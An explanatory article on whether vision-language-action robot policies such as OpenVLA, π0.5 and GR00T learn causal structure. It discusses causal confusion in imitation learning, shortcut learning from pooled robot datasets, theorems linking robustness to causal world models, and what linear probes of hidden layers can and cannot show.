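# Do vision-language-action robot policies encode causal structure, and does it help them in new scenes?

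## Vision-language-action policies and three meanings of causal structure

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to answer questions about pictures, and then train it on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks. These policies do well when the test resembles the recordings. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that places alphabet soup into a basket on command. The policy put the soup on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left.

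The robot failed after the basket was moved, even though the instruction was the same and the basket was in view. The network may have registered the new position but failed to act on it. Or the basket may never have affected the movement, and the arm repeated a motion that used to end in the right place. A video of the failure is consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them requires evidence about causal structure, meaning which parts of the picture and the instruction cause the movement, and whether the network contains anything that corresponds to the relations between soup, basket and arm. "Causal structure" has at least three meanings, and an experiment that tests one may provide no evidence about the others. The three are easier to distinguish after seeing how a policy turns a picture into a movement.

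### One control step

OpenVLA (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is an open policy with seven billion parameters. At each step it receives one camera image and a text instruction. Two vision encoders divide the image into patches, 256 according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025), and turn each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. OpenVLA also splits the instruction into word pieces called tokens, turns each token into a vector of the same length, and joins the two sets of vectors into a single sequence.

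The language model, Llama 2, passes this sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the sequence, and these vectors are the network's activations. Within a layer, attention combines information from different positions, using weights computed from the activations. The word "soup" can therefore change how much the patches showing the soup contribute to the movement.

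OpenVLA outputs each action as text tokens. An action consists of seven numbers that set how far the gripper shifts and turns and whether it closes. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and assigned each bin one of the 256 tokens that the language model used least. The model emits seven tokens, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats with a new image, about six times a second on a single graphics card. OpenVLA keeps no record of earlier images, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. Each movement therefore depends only on the current image, the instruction and the trained weights.

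Later policies differ mainly in how they output actions. Kim, Finn and Liang's OpenVLA-OFT replaces the action tokens with a small output network that produces continuous numbers. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a second network, the action expert, which has its own weights and attends to the vision-language model at every layer. The expert produces an action chunk, a sequence of consecutive future movements, all at once.

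Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, train the expert by flow matching. They take a chunk *a* from a demonstration, a chunk of random noise *ω* and a number *τ* between 0 and 1, and mix them:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*

The expert receives the mixture *x* and learns to estimate the difference between *a* and *ω*, which is the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. In use, the expert starts from pure noise, estimates the direction, moves the noise part of the way and estimates again. After ten such steps, the noise has become a chunk that the robot can execute. Diffusion, the older method that some other policies use, also produces actions by removing noise in steps.

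NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) uses the same training method but connects its action generator to the vision-language model differently. The generator is a diffusion transformer, a network originally designed for diffusion, and it produces chunks of 16 actions in four denoising steps. It reads the vision-language model through cross-attention, in which positions in one network attend to positions in another. It reads only the twelfth layer's activations, so nothing the language model computes in later layers can affect the robot's actions. The developers found that using a middle layer gave faster inference and higher success than using the last one.

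π0.5 and GR00T start from random noise, so the same image can produce somewhat different action chunks. If an experimenter changes the image while the noise also varies, either change could explain a difference in the output. Each denoising step also has its own activations, so an experimenter who reads or overwrites them must specify both the layer and the step.

The full π0.5 system adds a written stage as well. The model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movement from the subtask and the camera view. Black and colleagues express this as a product:

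P(actions, subtask | view, instruction) = P(actions | view, subtask) × P(subtask | view, instruction)

In this design, the instruction affects the arm's movements only through the subtask. A robot can choose the wrong subtask or carry out the right one badly, and the two errors may look the same to an observer.

### LIBERO and the kinds of new scene

Users normally fine-tune a policy for a particular robot or set of tasks by continuing its training on a smaller collection of demonstrations. Much of the research on causal structure uses policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The simulator determines whether each attempt succeeded. Fine-tuned policies have success rates above 90 per cent, and Grant and colleagues cite 97.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT.

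Such scores don't necessarily show that a policy uses its instruction. In the LIBERO-Object test in *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each of ten scenes holds six objects, and the benchmark's own instruction for a scene always names the same one. A policy that recognised the scene could therefore fetch the right object while ignoring the instruction. This is harder in LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks fit the same camera view.

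"New scene" covers several departures from the training data, and they make different demands:

- *Moved objects.* The soup and the basket are the familiar ones, in places where no demonstration put them.
- *New backgrounds.* The wall, the light or the tablecloth changes, and the correct movement stays as it was.
- *New objects.* The object may be an unfamiliar specimen of a known kind, such as another mug, or belong to a category that the robot data never contained.
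- *New tasks.* The instruction asks for something that the demonstrations never paired with this scene, even if every object in it is familiar.

Experiments by Black and colleagues give a reason for keeping these apart. They trained versions of π0.5 without web data (picture captions, questions about images, and object locations). These versions showed no statistically significant difference in performance on household chores in mock homes the policy had never seen, but did significantly worse when the instruction named an object from an unseen category. A training ingredient can matter a good deal for one kind of new scene and hardly at all for another, so a claim that a policy "generalises better" is of little use unless it specifies the kind of new scene.

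### Policies in use in late 2026

The basic VLA design is three years old and still dominant. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces it to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023, and Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use it. Google DeepMind announced its newest version on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA model. Physical Intelligence has moved on to π0.7, and since October it has offered its latest models to outside developers through a hosted service.

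Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google measured between 30 and 100 per cent more success than with the previous version, depending on the task, and a 96 per cent success rate at sorting car parts in two Mercedes-Benz plants. The robot maker's chief executive credits part of that performance to a few weeks of further training. Google also turns recordings of a real scene into thousands of simulated trials, so that the robot learns new objects and scenes faster. Physical Intelligence, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), likewise invites customers to upload their own data and fine-tune. These are sensible ways to make a new scene familiar, but they tell us little about what a policy does in a scene for which nobody has prepared it.

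Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes absent from the training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink, and scored the share of steps completed. In a separate experiment in mock homes, they varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Performance generally improved as the number of places increased, and the 104-place version did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) relays another company claim, that π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, though it had no demonstrations of folding with those arms.

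All of these results come from the developers themselves, and even if they are accurate, they don't show how the policies succeed. A policy trained in a hundred kitchens may track dishes and sinks, or the next kitchen may closely resemble one from its training. π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO's few scenes is among the policies that Grant and colleagues found brittle. The two findings are compatible because the training data differ so much, but whether π0.5 encodes causal structure can only be answered for a specific version and its training.

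Studying a policy's internal representations requires access to its activations, so the evidence comes mostly from models with public weights: OpenVLA, π0.5, SmolVLA and the GR00T series up to N1.7. Construction Physics describes π0.5 as widely used but no longer its maker's most advanced model. Findings about π0.5 may or may not carry over to Gemini Robotics 2.5 or π0.7.

### Observing and intervening

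Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation much of causal inference now uses, distinguishes seeing that something is the case from making it the case. Suppose that in every demonstration given to a robot, a milk carton stands just behind the basket. The whole arrangement shifts by a few centimetres between recordings, with the carton and basket moving together. Someone who studies the recordings can therefore predict the arm's movement perfectly from the carton's position. In symbols, P(movement | carton at *c*) changes with *c*.

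Pearl writes the other quantity as P(movement | do(carton at *c*)). One finds it by moving the carton to *c* and leaving the basket alone. If the arm still goes to the basket, the carton was only correlated with the movement. If the arm follows the carton, the policy has learned the wrong landmark. The arm may also ignore both objects and go to a spot fixed by its training, which one can detect by moving the basket as well. More recordings of the same arrangement would not distinguish these policies.

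The task and the policy each have a causal structure. In the task, the basket's position determines where the robot must release the soup. In the policy, anything that changes the output is a cause of it, which can include irrelevant objects such as milk cartons. Every policy has some causal structure in this second sense because it is a mechanism, so the interesting question is how closely that structure matches the task's.

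The same reasoning applies inside the network. An experimenter can observe which activations accompany a reach to the left, or intervene by overwriting them and checking whether the arm moves elsewhere. The main problem with interventions is that a blacked-out basket or an artificial activation may be unlike anything that occurred in training. The arm's response may then reflect that unfamiliarity more than the loss of the basket or the original activation.

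### Three meanings of causal structure

**Causal dependence** concerns inputs and outputs. A policy has it when its action changes with the task-relevant causes and stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, give the second half a formal statement. They divide the image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and the nuisance region, which holds everything else, such as wall colour and reflections. For an ideal expert,

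P(action | whole image) = P(action | robot, task-relevant objects and surfaces)

so the nuisance region adds nothing once the rest is known. Both halves of the definition are necessary. A policy that makes the same movement whatever it sees is perfectly indifferent to the wallpaper. The division also depends on the instruction, since butter on the table is clutter while the robot fetches soup and becomes the target as soon as someone asks for butter.

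**Used representation** means an internal encoding of objects or relations that the policy relies on when it chooses an action. Researchers often establish that the encoding exists with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity, such as the basket's position, from the activations. But a successful probe does not show that the policy relies on the encoding. Zhang and colleagues object to probing because information can exist in a network without contributing to its decisions, and Jiang and colleagues report policies whose activations reveal the instructed object while the arm reaches for another one.

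An **effect model** is an internal prediction of how an action will change the scene, for instance that closing the gripper here will lift the soup but closing it two centimetres further on will knock it over. Ordinary VLA training does not require one. OpenVLA is trained to predict only action tokens, and π0.5 to predict text and actions, but neither is trained to predict the next image. GR00T N1 comes somewhat closer. For videos without robot commands, it learns to predict a code derived from two frames, which a decoder can combine with the earlier frame to rebuild the later one. World-action models learn to predict future images along with actions, though one of them, Fast-WAM, skips the explicit image prediction when it controls a robot. In a plain VLA policy, an effect model would have to arise as a by-product of imitation.

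### One task, three different policies

A hypothetical policy follows the instruction "put the soup in the basket" using only reflexes. Each patch of soup-label red pushes the arm slightly left or right, depending on which side of the gripper it is on, and a similar rule for wicker takes over once the gripper is full. The arm follows the soup or the basket when either is moved, but repainting the wall has no effect. This policy has causal dependence, but no part of it represents the soup or the soup's relation to the basket, and it predicts nothing. Tests that change the input, such as moving an object, masking part of the image or rewording the instruction, would reveal the dependence but not how the network produces it. The boundary between this sense of causal structure and the next is soft, because information about the soup has to pass through the activations, and a probe might reconstruct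 the soup's position from the sum of all the pushes.

A different policy works by lookup. It recognises the room, retrieves the basket's position from training, and steers the arm there. The arm goes somewhere else if an experimenter overwrites the position stored in the policy's activations, so the policy does use that representation. But it still drops the soup at the old position when someone moves the real basket. Grant and colleagues copied activations between tasks and concluded that fine-tuned policies do something like this.

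The lookup policy also shows how probe results can be misleading. If the basket stays where it was during training, its remembered and true positions match, so a probe will seem to read its true position from the activations. Researchers can distinguish memory from perception only by moving the basket. To show that a policy uses a representation, they therefore need to test the probe in scenes without such coincidences, then show that intervening on the activations changes the movement in the expected direction.

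Finally, a world-action model could predict the effects of actions without using those predictions to choose what to do. One part of the network might correctly predict what each possible grip would do to the soup, while the part that issues commands does not use that prediction and repeats whatever usually happened in this scene. The effect model would then not help the robot. The world-action models in Jiang and colleagues' study also went mostly for the wrong object, which suggests that learning to predict images does not by itself prevent this kind of repetition. A test for an effect model has to hold the scene fixed and vary the action, since a network that has only learned what tends to come next in the recordings can produce convincing pictures of the future without representing what the action contributes. Testing whether the forecast affects control requires disturbing the prediction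 and checking whether the action changes.

The three should help in different situations. Indifference to nuisance regions should help with new backgrounds, and dependence on object positions should help when objects move. For a new task in a familiar scene, the policy has to use the instruction to select among the objects it encodes. An effect model might help where no demonstrated movement fits. These are hypotheses. A policy can also succeed in a new scene without a strong form of any of the three, if its training included enough similar scenes.

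## Why demonstrations can teach correlates instead of causes

VLA policies learn mostly by imitation. Training compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, called the loss. The loss depends on the policy's action, not on which part of the input led to it. If two features always occur together in the demonstrations, a policy can reach the same loss by relying on either.

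### One hundred demonstrations and two policies

Suppose a robot learns from 100 demonstrations, 50 in scene A and 50 in scene B. The scenes are different rooms, each with a cup and a bowl on the table. The instruction is always "pick up the cup" in scene A and "pick up the bowl" in scene B. One policy chooses the object based only on the instruction. Another ignores the instruction and relies on the scene, reaching for the cup whenever it detects scene A's wallpaper.

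| Scene and instruction | In the training data? | Instruction-reading policy | Scene-reading policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "cup" | yes | cup | cup |
| B, "bowl" | yes | bowl | bowl |
| A, "bowl" | no | bowl | cup |
| B, "cup" | no | cup | bowl |

The loss is often the average of −log P(demonstrated object | scene, instruction) over the recordings. Both policies always give the demonstrated object a probability of 1, so both have a loss of zero. Holding back 20 recordings for validation would not distinguish them, because those recordings contain the same two pairings, and distinguishing them requires a swapped instruction.

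This changes if just 10 of the 100 training recordings are swapped, five in each room. A policy that uses only the scene can then at best give the usual object a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.33. The policy that uses the instruction still has zero loss, so training now favours using the instruction, although a large network might also memorise the ten exceptions.

### Causal confusion

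*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave this problem its name. It describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person driving. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well. It drives badly on the road, because the light is an effect of braking and stays off until the network brakes. The second network drives better despite having less information.

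In the toy case, the people who collected the data created the correlation by pairing rooms with instructions. In driving, it arises because what happened a moment ago affects both what the camera shows now and what the driver does now, so traces of the last action are correlated with the next one. The correlation holds while the expert is driving, but it can fail once the network's own actions determine what the camera shows.

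Beyond the driving illustration, de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations but gave some an extra input that revealed the previous action. In the Atari games, this was a small number drawn on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy given the number had a lower validation loss but also a lower game score.

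The same paper also cites figures from an earlier study of driving in the video game GTA V. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the held-out demonstrations better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 versus 0.989, where lower is better). But it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, and the counts varied widely. This is weaker evidence than the Atari result because a record of past positions contains useful information as well as traces of past actions.

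A statistical test on the recordings can fail to find the true causes. De Haan and colleagues tried this approach on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to climb a hill. The two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant variable shared 0.65. Standard methods next check whether each variable still shares information with the expert's current action once the previous state and action are known. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits because the past almost completely determines the present state, so the test would have identified none of the variables as a cause.

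Their remedy was to train one network to act on any subset of the inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subsets that earned high rewards. On both control tasks, this intervention selected the true causes and left out the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a milder intervention, choosing each episode's starting state.

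Later work focused on policies that copy the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the "copycat problem." OpenVLA receives only the current image, so it cannot copy from a history, though that image still shows the arm's pose and whether the gripper is closed. For VLA policies, the bigger concern is probably that demonstrations pair particular scenes with particular tasks.

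### Shortcuts in pooled robot datasets

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for such pairings in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many VLA developers use for pretraining. They say a policy takes a shortcut when its actions depend on features that are irrelevant to the task. They studied 27 of the collection's sub-datasets, most of which contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. The images also form separate clusters, with much less overlap than in ordinary vision datasets. The collection is much like a larger version of the two rooms in the toy case, because the look of the scene shows which laboratory recorded it, and that narrows down the task.

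They measure the link between the task *u* and the irrelevant features *v* with normalised mutual information:

*Ī* = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*))

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and *I* is the information that *u* and *v* share. *Ī* is 0 if the scene gives no information about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally weighted sub-datasets that have no tasks or scenes in common, and in which task and scene vary independently,

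*Ī* = 4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and scenes inside both. The toy case has no variety inside either room, so *C* = 0 and *Ī* = 1. With four equally common instructions and four camera positions in each room, *C* = 8 and *Ī* falls to a third. The scene still reveals the room, but the room no longer determines the task, so a policy that reads only the scene can't reach zero loss.

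Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on *Ī* that falls as the sub-datasets share more tasks and scenes. The limit does not hold in general. For example, suppose one sub-dataset has 99 per cent cup tasks and 99 per cent scene A, and the other has 99 per cent bowl tasks and 99 per cent scene B, with task and scene independent within each. Every task and scene occurs in both, so the formula gives a limit of zero, but the true value of *Ī* is about 0.86. The proof treats shared items as equally common in both sub-datasets. Overlap has to be frequent to weaken the correlation, so a handful of shared recordings may have little effect.

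#### Tests in simulation and on a robot

A simulation experiment used tasks from LIBERO-Spatial in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate and the bowl's starting position varies. Half of the training data paired certain bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different positions with another range. The test swapped these pairings, so each set of positions appeared with the other set's camera angles. The experiment covered three policies: a vision-only policy and MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, both trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5. When the camera ranges were narrow and widely separated, the policies went to the position that had been paired with the camera angle in training and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced reliance on this shortcut and raised success above zero for all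 three policies.

More variety did not always help. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, each angle became a cue for its task, and MiniVLA's success on crossed pairings fell to zero.

These simulations show what makes a policy depend on the camera angle, but they can't show whether it uses the instruction. The researchers left only one bowl in the scene, so a policy could succeed by finding the bowl and ignoring the words. They also chose camera settings near the point where behaviour changes, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in ordinary datasets.

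A test on a real robot arm is closer to the toy case. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of "place tissue bag into the plate" with the left camera and 20 of "place snack bag into the plate" with the right one. Both bags were always on the table. They fine-tuned π0 on data of this kind and then swapped the cameras. People scored each trial from video, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

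| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Two paired sub-datasets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Each condition had ten trials. A rate of 0.75 is impossible in ten trials, so the figures probably pool both swaps, which would mean 4 successes in 20 for the first policy and 15 in 20 for the second. That is a large difference for a small experiment. The third object's recordings never show the original bags in a swapped pairing. They show only that the same instruction can go with either camera, but this was enough for the policy to stop using the camera as a cue for the other two objects.

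#### Why the scene tends to win

Either the camera or the words would have fitted the data, so the loss does not explain why π0 relied on the camera. Xing and colleagues suggest that the reason is scale. In Open X-Embodiment, instructions are similar across sub-datasets, while images differ widely. They analyse a linear model, *w*₁*u* + *w*₂*v* + *b*, that starts with zero weights. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to its input's covariance with the target, so the input with the larger spread gains weight faster.

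Suppose the instruction is coded as ±1 and the scene as ±10, and the two always agree. A linear model trained from zero weights then gives the scene ten times the weight of the instruction. The scene's values are also ten times larger, so it contributes 100 times as much to the output. If someone swaps the instruction, the output still follows the scene. A VLA policy is far from linear and starts from pretrained weights, so this is only a plausible account. However, the real-robot result shows that π0's pretraining did not prevent the shortcut.

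The researchers did not identify which correlations policies trained on the full collection use, but they give one suggestive case. In a simulator, three of these policies picked up a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The coke task occurs in only one sub-dataset, and the spoon task comes from another.

### Does success under every shift require a causal model?

The evidence so far shows how a policy can do well on its training data without learning the causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent must learn the causes to do well however its environment changes.

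Their causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. This covers more than de Haan and colleagues' graph, which shows only which inputs drive the expert's action. The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or moving an object by a set distance. The agent may also face mixtures, in which chance decides which intervention takes place. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable expected score and its own:

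*δ* = E[score of the best policy] − E[score of the agent's policy]

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is at most *δ* under every mixture of local interventions, one can use its policies to compute an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. The model's errors grow in proportion to *δ* when *δ* is small, and the model is exact when *δ* is zero. When *δ* is above zero, weak causal links may be missing. The result holds for almost all tasks in which the best policy depends on how the environment behaves and the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

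The agent in the theorem gets a description of the intervention, *σ*, but no further training. Its policy has the form π(decision | observation, *σ*). A VLA policy gets no such description and has to detect from the image that the basket has moved. The theorem still applies to a VLA policy that copes without the description, because that policy could be given *σ* and ignore it.

#### How to extract a causal model from decisions

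The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine an agent that labels sealed cans as full or empty and scores 1 for each correct label. An investigator wants to know *p*, the probability that a can is full when the filling machine is on, but can observe only the agent's labels. The investigator tells the agent that the machine will be on with probability *q*, and that otherwise someone will empty the can. The expected advantage of answering "full" over "empty" is

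*q*(2*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*)

which is zero at *q* = 1/(2*p*). If a perfect agent switches from "empty" to "full" at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, which places *p* between 0.76 and 0.84.

Repeating the procedure with the machine off gives a second probability. If it differs from the first, the machine's state affects whether cans are full. The general proof begins with the variables that affect the score directly and works backwards through their causes, holding the other variables fixed. It assumes that the investigator knows the scoring rule and the list of variables.

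#### What the theorem implies for robot policies

The theorem implies that an agent robust to every shift has learned a causal model, but a policy's failure under some shift does not prove that it lacks causal knowledge. The soup policy that missed the moved basket might have learned a good deal about how baskets, cans and grippers interact, and failed because it used that knowledge badly. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts will have learned part of the causal model, but they have not proved it. A high benchmark score does not satisfy the theorem's premise either, because a benchmark tests a limited set of changes and the theorem requires low regret under every shift.

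The theorem also does not imply that a linear probe could find the causal model. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who knew the agent's decision under every intervention could work the model out. This equivalence concerns only inputs and outputs, so a table listing the right decision for every intervention would satisfy it without any internal variable for the position of the basket. In a neural network, the information might be spread across many layers in a form that no linear classifier can read. The theorem therefore can't establish that a policy represents causal structure internally and uses that representation to act.

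The condition on decisions is a more basic obstacle, because a robot's movements change the scene that determines whether it succeeds. Richens and Everitt exclude most control tasks for this reason, though they expected their result to extend to such tasks. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* also drops the assumption that the agent is told its task or environment, so any knowledge of the world must be in the agent's memory of its observations. This is hard to apply to a policy without memory, such as OpenVLA. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) limits average regret instead of worst-case regret and allows for agents that choose partly at random.

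A related theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the idea of an effect model. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. An agent with low regret across a rich enough set of multi-step goals must have learned approximately how its actions change the environment. An agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without that knowledge. LIBERO's 40 tasks are far from such a rich set of goals, so a high score there does not imply an effect model either.

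## Reading object states and action effects from hidden layers

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns decisions, so it does not establish whether a trained policy internally represents where the basket is. Researchers using linear probes to look for such representations report high scores for OpenVLA and π0.5 on questions such as whether the bowl is in the gripper, how much of the task remains and how the image will change over the next few steps. These scores are hard to interpret because a probe, like the policy, learns from recordings, so it can rely on something that merely correlates with the answer, just as a policy can rely on the wallpaper.

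### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, an experimenter runs the policy with its weights frozen and saves one layer's activations for every frame. Each frame also needs a label, such as 1 if the bowl is on the plate and 0 if it isn't, which a simulator can supply. If *h* is the activation vector for a frame, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The dot product multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to raise the probability that the probe gives to the correct labels. For a continuous quantity such as a height, the experimenter usually drops σ, fits *w* · *h* + *b* directly and reports

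*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the average scores 0.

Experimenters use a linear probe because a large nonlinear network could work out the bowl's position from raw pixels by itself, so its success would reveal little about the policy. A linear probe can only weight and add numbers that the policy has already computed. It can still memorise its training data, since OpenVLA's vectors have 4,096 entries and a small dataset may have only a few thousand frames. Experimenters therefore score it on held-out data. High held-out accuracy means that some weighted sum of the activations correlates with the label in data of the same kind. That correlation may not hold after someone rearranges the table, and later layers may not use the sum.

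### Object and action states in OpenVLA

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial. In all ten tasks, the robot must put a black bowl on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its location, for example "between the plate and the ramekin". The researchers ran the policy until they had five successful episodes of every task, 50 in all. They saved activations from the embedding layer and the language model's 32 blocks, and trained two probes on each of these 33 layers, one for object states and one for action states.

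The labels are atoms, which are yes-or-no statements about particular objects. The 224 object atoms cover relations, such as on(bowl_1, plate_1) and left-of, and properties, such as whether a drawer is open. The 12 action atoms record whether the robot has grasped an object and which object it should be moving towards. Hand-written detector functions determined whether each atom was true in each frame. A probe outputs a probability for each of its atoms at once, and the researchers averaged the accuracies over atoms of the same type. They kept each episode entirely in the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and splitting an episode would have put near-copies of test frames in the training set.

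Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object and action states, and was clearly lower only at layer 0, the embedding layer. Lu and colleagues had expected object states to be most readable in early layers and action states in later ones, as work on language models had suggested, but they found no such order. They suggest the data may have made the classification so easy that any difference between layers disappeared. Apart from the two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always carries a bowl to the plate.

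#### What an accuracy of 0.90 can mean

The same repetition makes the main result hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues removed atoms that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the training frames, but did no further balancing. A probe that always outputs "true" would therefore score 0.92 on an atom that is true in 92 per cent of frames, and one that always outputs "false" would score 0.97 on an atom that is true in 3 per cent. The paper gives no baseline for constant guesses, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.90 comes from the activations.

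The later layers probably contain information about the atoms beyond how often each one is true. A probe that made a constant guess would need only *b* and would score the same at every layer, but layer 0 scored well below the others. This gap could also arise if the layer-0 probes trained badly.

That information may have little to do with perceiving the objects. Because the placements repeat, anything that identifies the task also determines most of the relations on the table, and the network receives the instruction as input. The phrase "in the top drawer of the wooden cabinet" gives the bowl's location without the camera image.

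Elapsed time can predict many of the atoms that change during an episode. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the robot usually grasps the bowl at step 40 and releases it at step 90, with each time varying uniformly by up to five steps either way. A clock that outputs "grasped" from step 40 to step 90 would be wrong for an average of 2.5 steps at each end, and so right in 95 per cent of frames. OpenVLA has no clock, but the arm's position in the image shows roughly how far the episode has progressed.

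#### Control tasks and unseen layouts

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task as a check for probes of language models. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a probe to predict these labels. The language model cannot have learned arbitrary labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity suggests that memorising would have been enough for the real task too.

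A robot version could divide each episode into tenths and assign a random label to each combination of task and tenth, giving 100 labels for Lu and colleagues' ten tasks. If a probe predicted these labels as accurately as it predicts on(bowl_1, plate_1), task identity and timing would be enough to explain the original score.

Controls in VLA research tend to be weaker than this. *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which looks for signs of upcoming failure in π0.5's action expert, compares its probes with probes trained on random labels. Other studies shuffle the true labels among the frames. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to time as well as to objects, so a probe that only tracks elapsed time easily beats a shuffled control.

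A better test would use new layouts. An experimenter could train the probe on the usual placements and then swap the plate and the ramekin, which reverses left-of(plate, ramekin). If the probe depends on the task or the time rather than the objects' positions, its output would stay the same after the swap.

Results also vary between models. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), who also use probes to build linear controllers, found that features relevant to action were hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA but easy to read in π0.5. This may not conflict with Lu and colleagues' result, since the two groups probed for different sets of features, but it makes a baseline for the OpenVLA result more desirable.

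### Reading task progress

In π0.5, at least, a linear probe can read the clock. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, fine-tuned the policy on ten tasks from VLABench, another simulated benchmark, and trained probes to predict

*τ* = 1 − *t*/*T*

where *t* is the current step of a demonstration and *T* is its last step. They call *τ* progress, though it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end and measures only the time remaining. By this definition, a demonstrator who pauses above the bowl is still making progress.

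A probe on layer 0 of π0.5's language model reached an *R*² of 0.95. Even nonlinear probes with many parameters did much worse with shuffled labels, so memorisation does not explain the score.

They then changed one noun in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", but kept the images and the robot's pose the same. The probe's output barely changed, even though an arm that has nearly finished with the pear has made no progress with the apple. This may be partly because the probe reads layer 0, which in the paper's notation is the input to the first block, where attention has not yet combined the image with the words. The probe reads the average over all positions, so changing a word can only shift its output by a fixed amount, whatever the image shows.

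Bhardwaj and colleagues use this test to distinguish weak from strong decodability. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on held-out data that resembles the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still predicts it correctly after researchers deliberately change the inputs that determine it. Lu and colleagues established only weak decodability by this standard.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a new probe at layer 10 to respond to the instruction, adding examples with swapped instructions, all labelled *τ* = 1. Its output stays near 1 when the instruction names the wrong object and falls normally when it names the right one, but *R*² on ordinary data drops to 0.33. They count this as strong decodability. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects when the arm's behaviour doesn't match the instruction, since the added labels reward this. Such a probe would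 be useful, but it would not measure progress with the apple.

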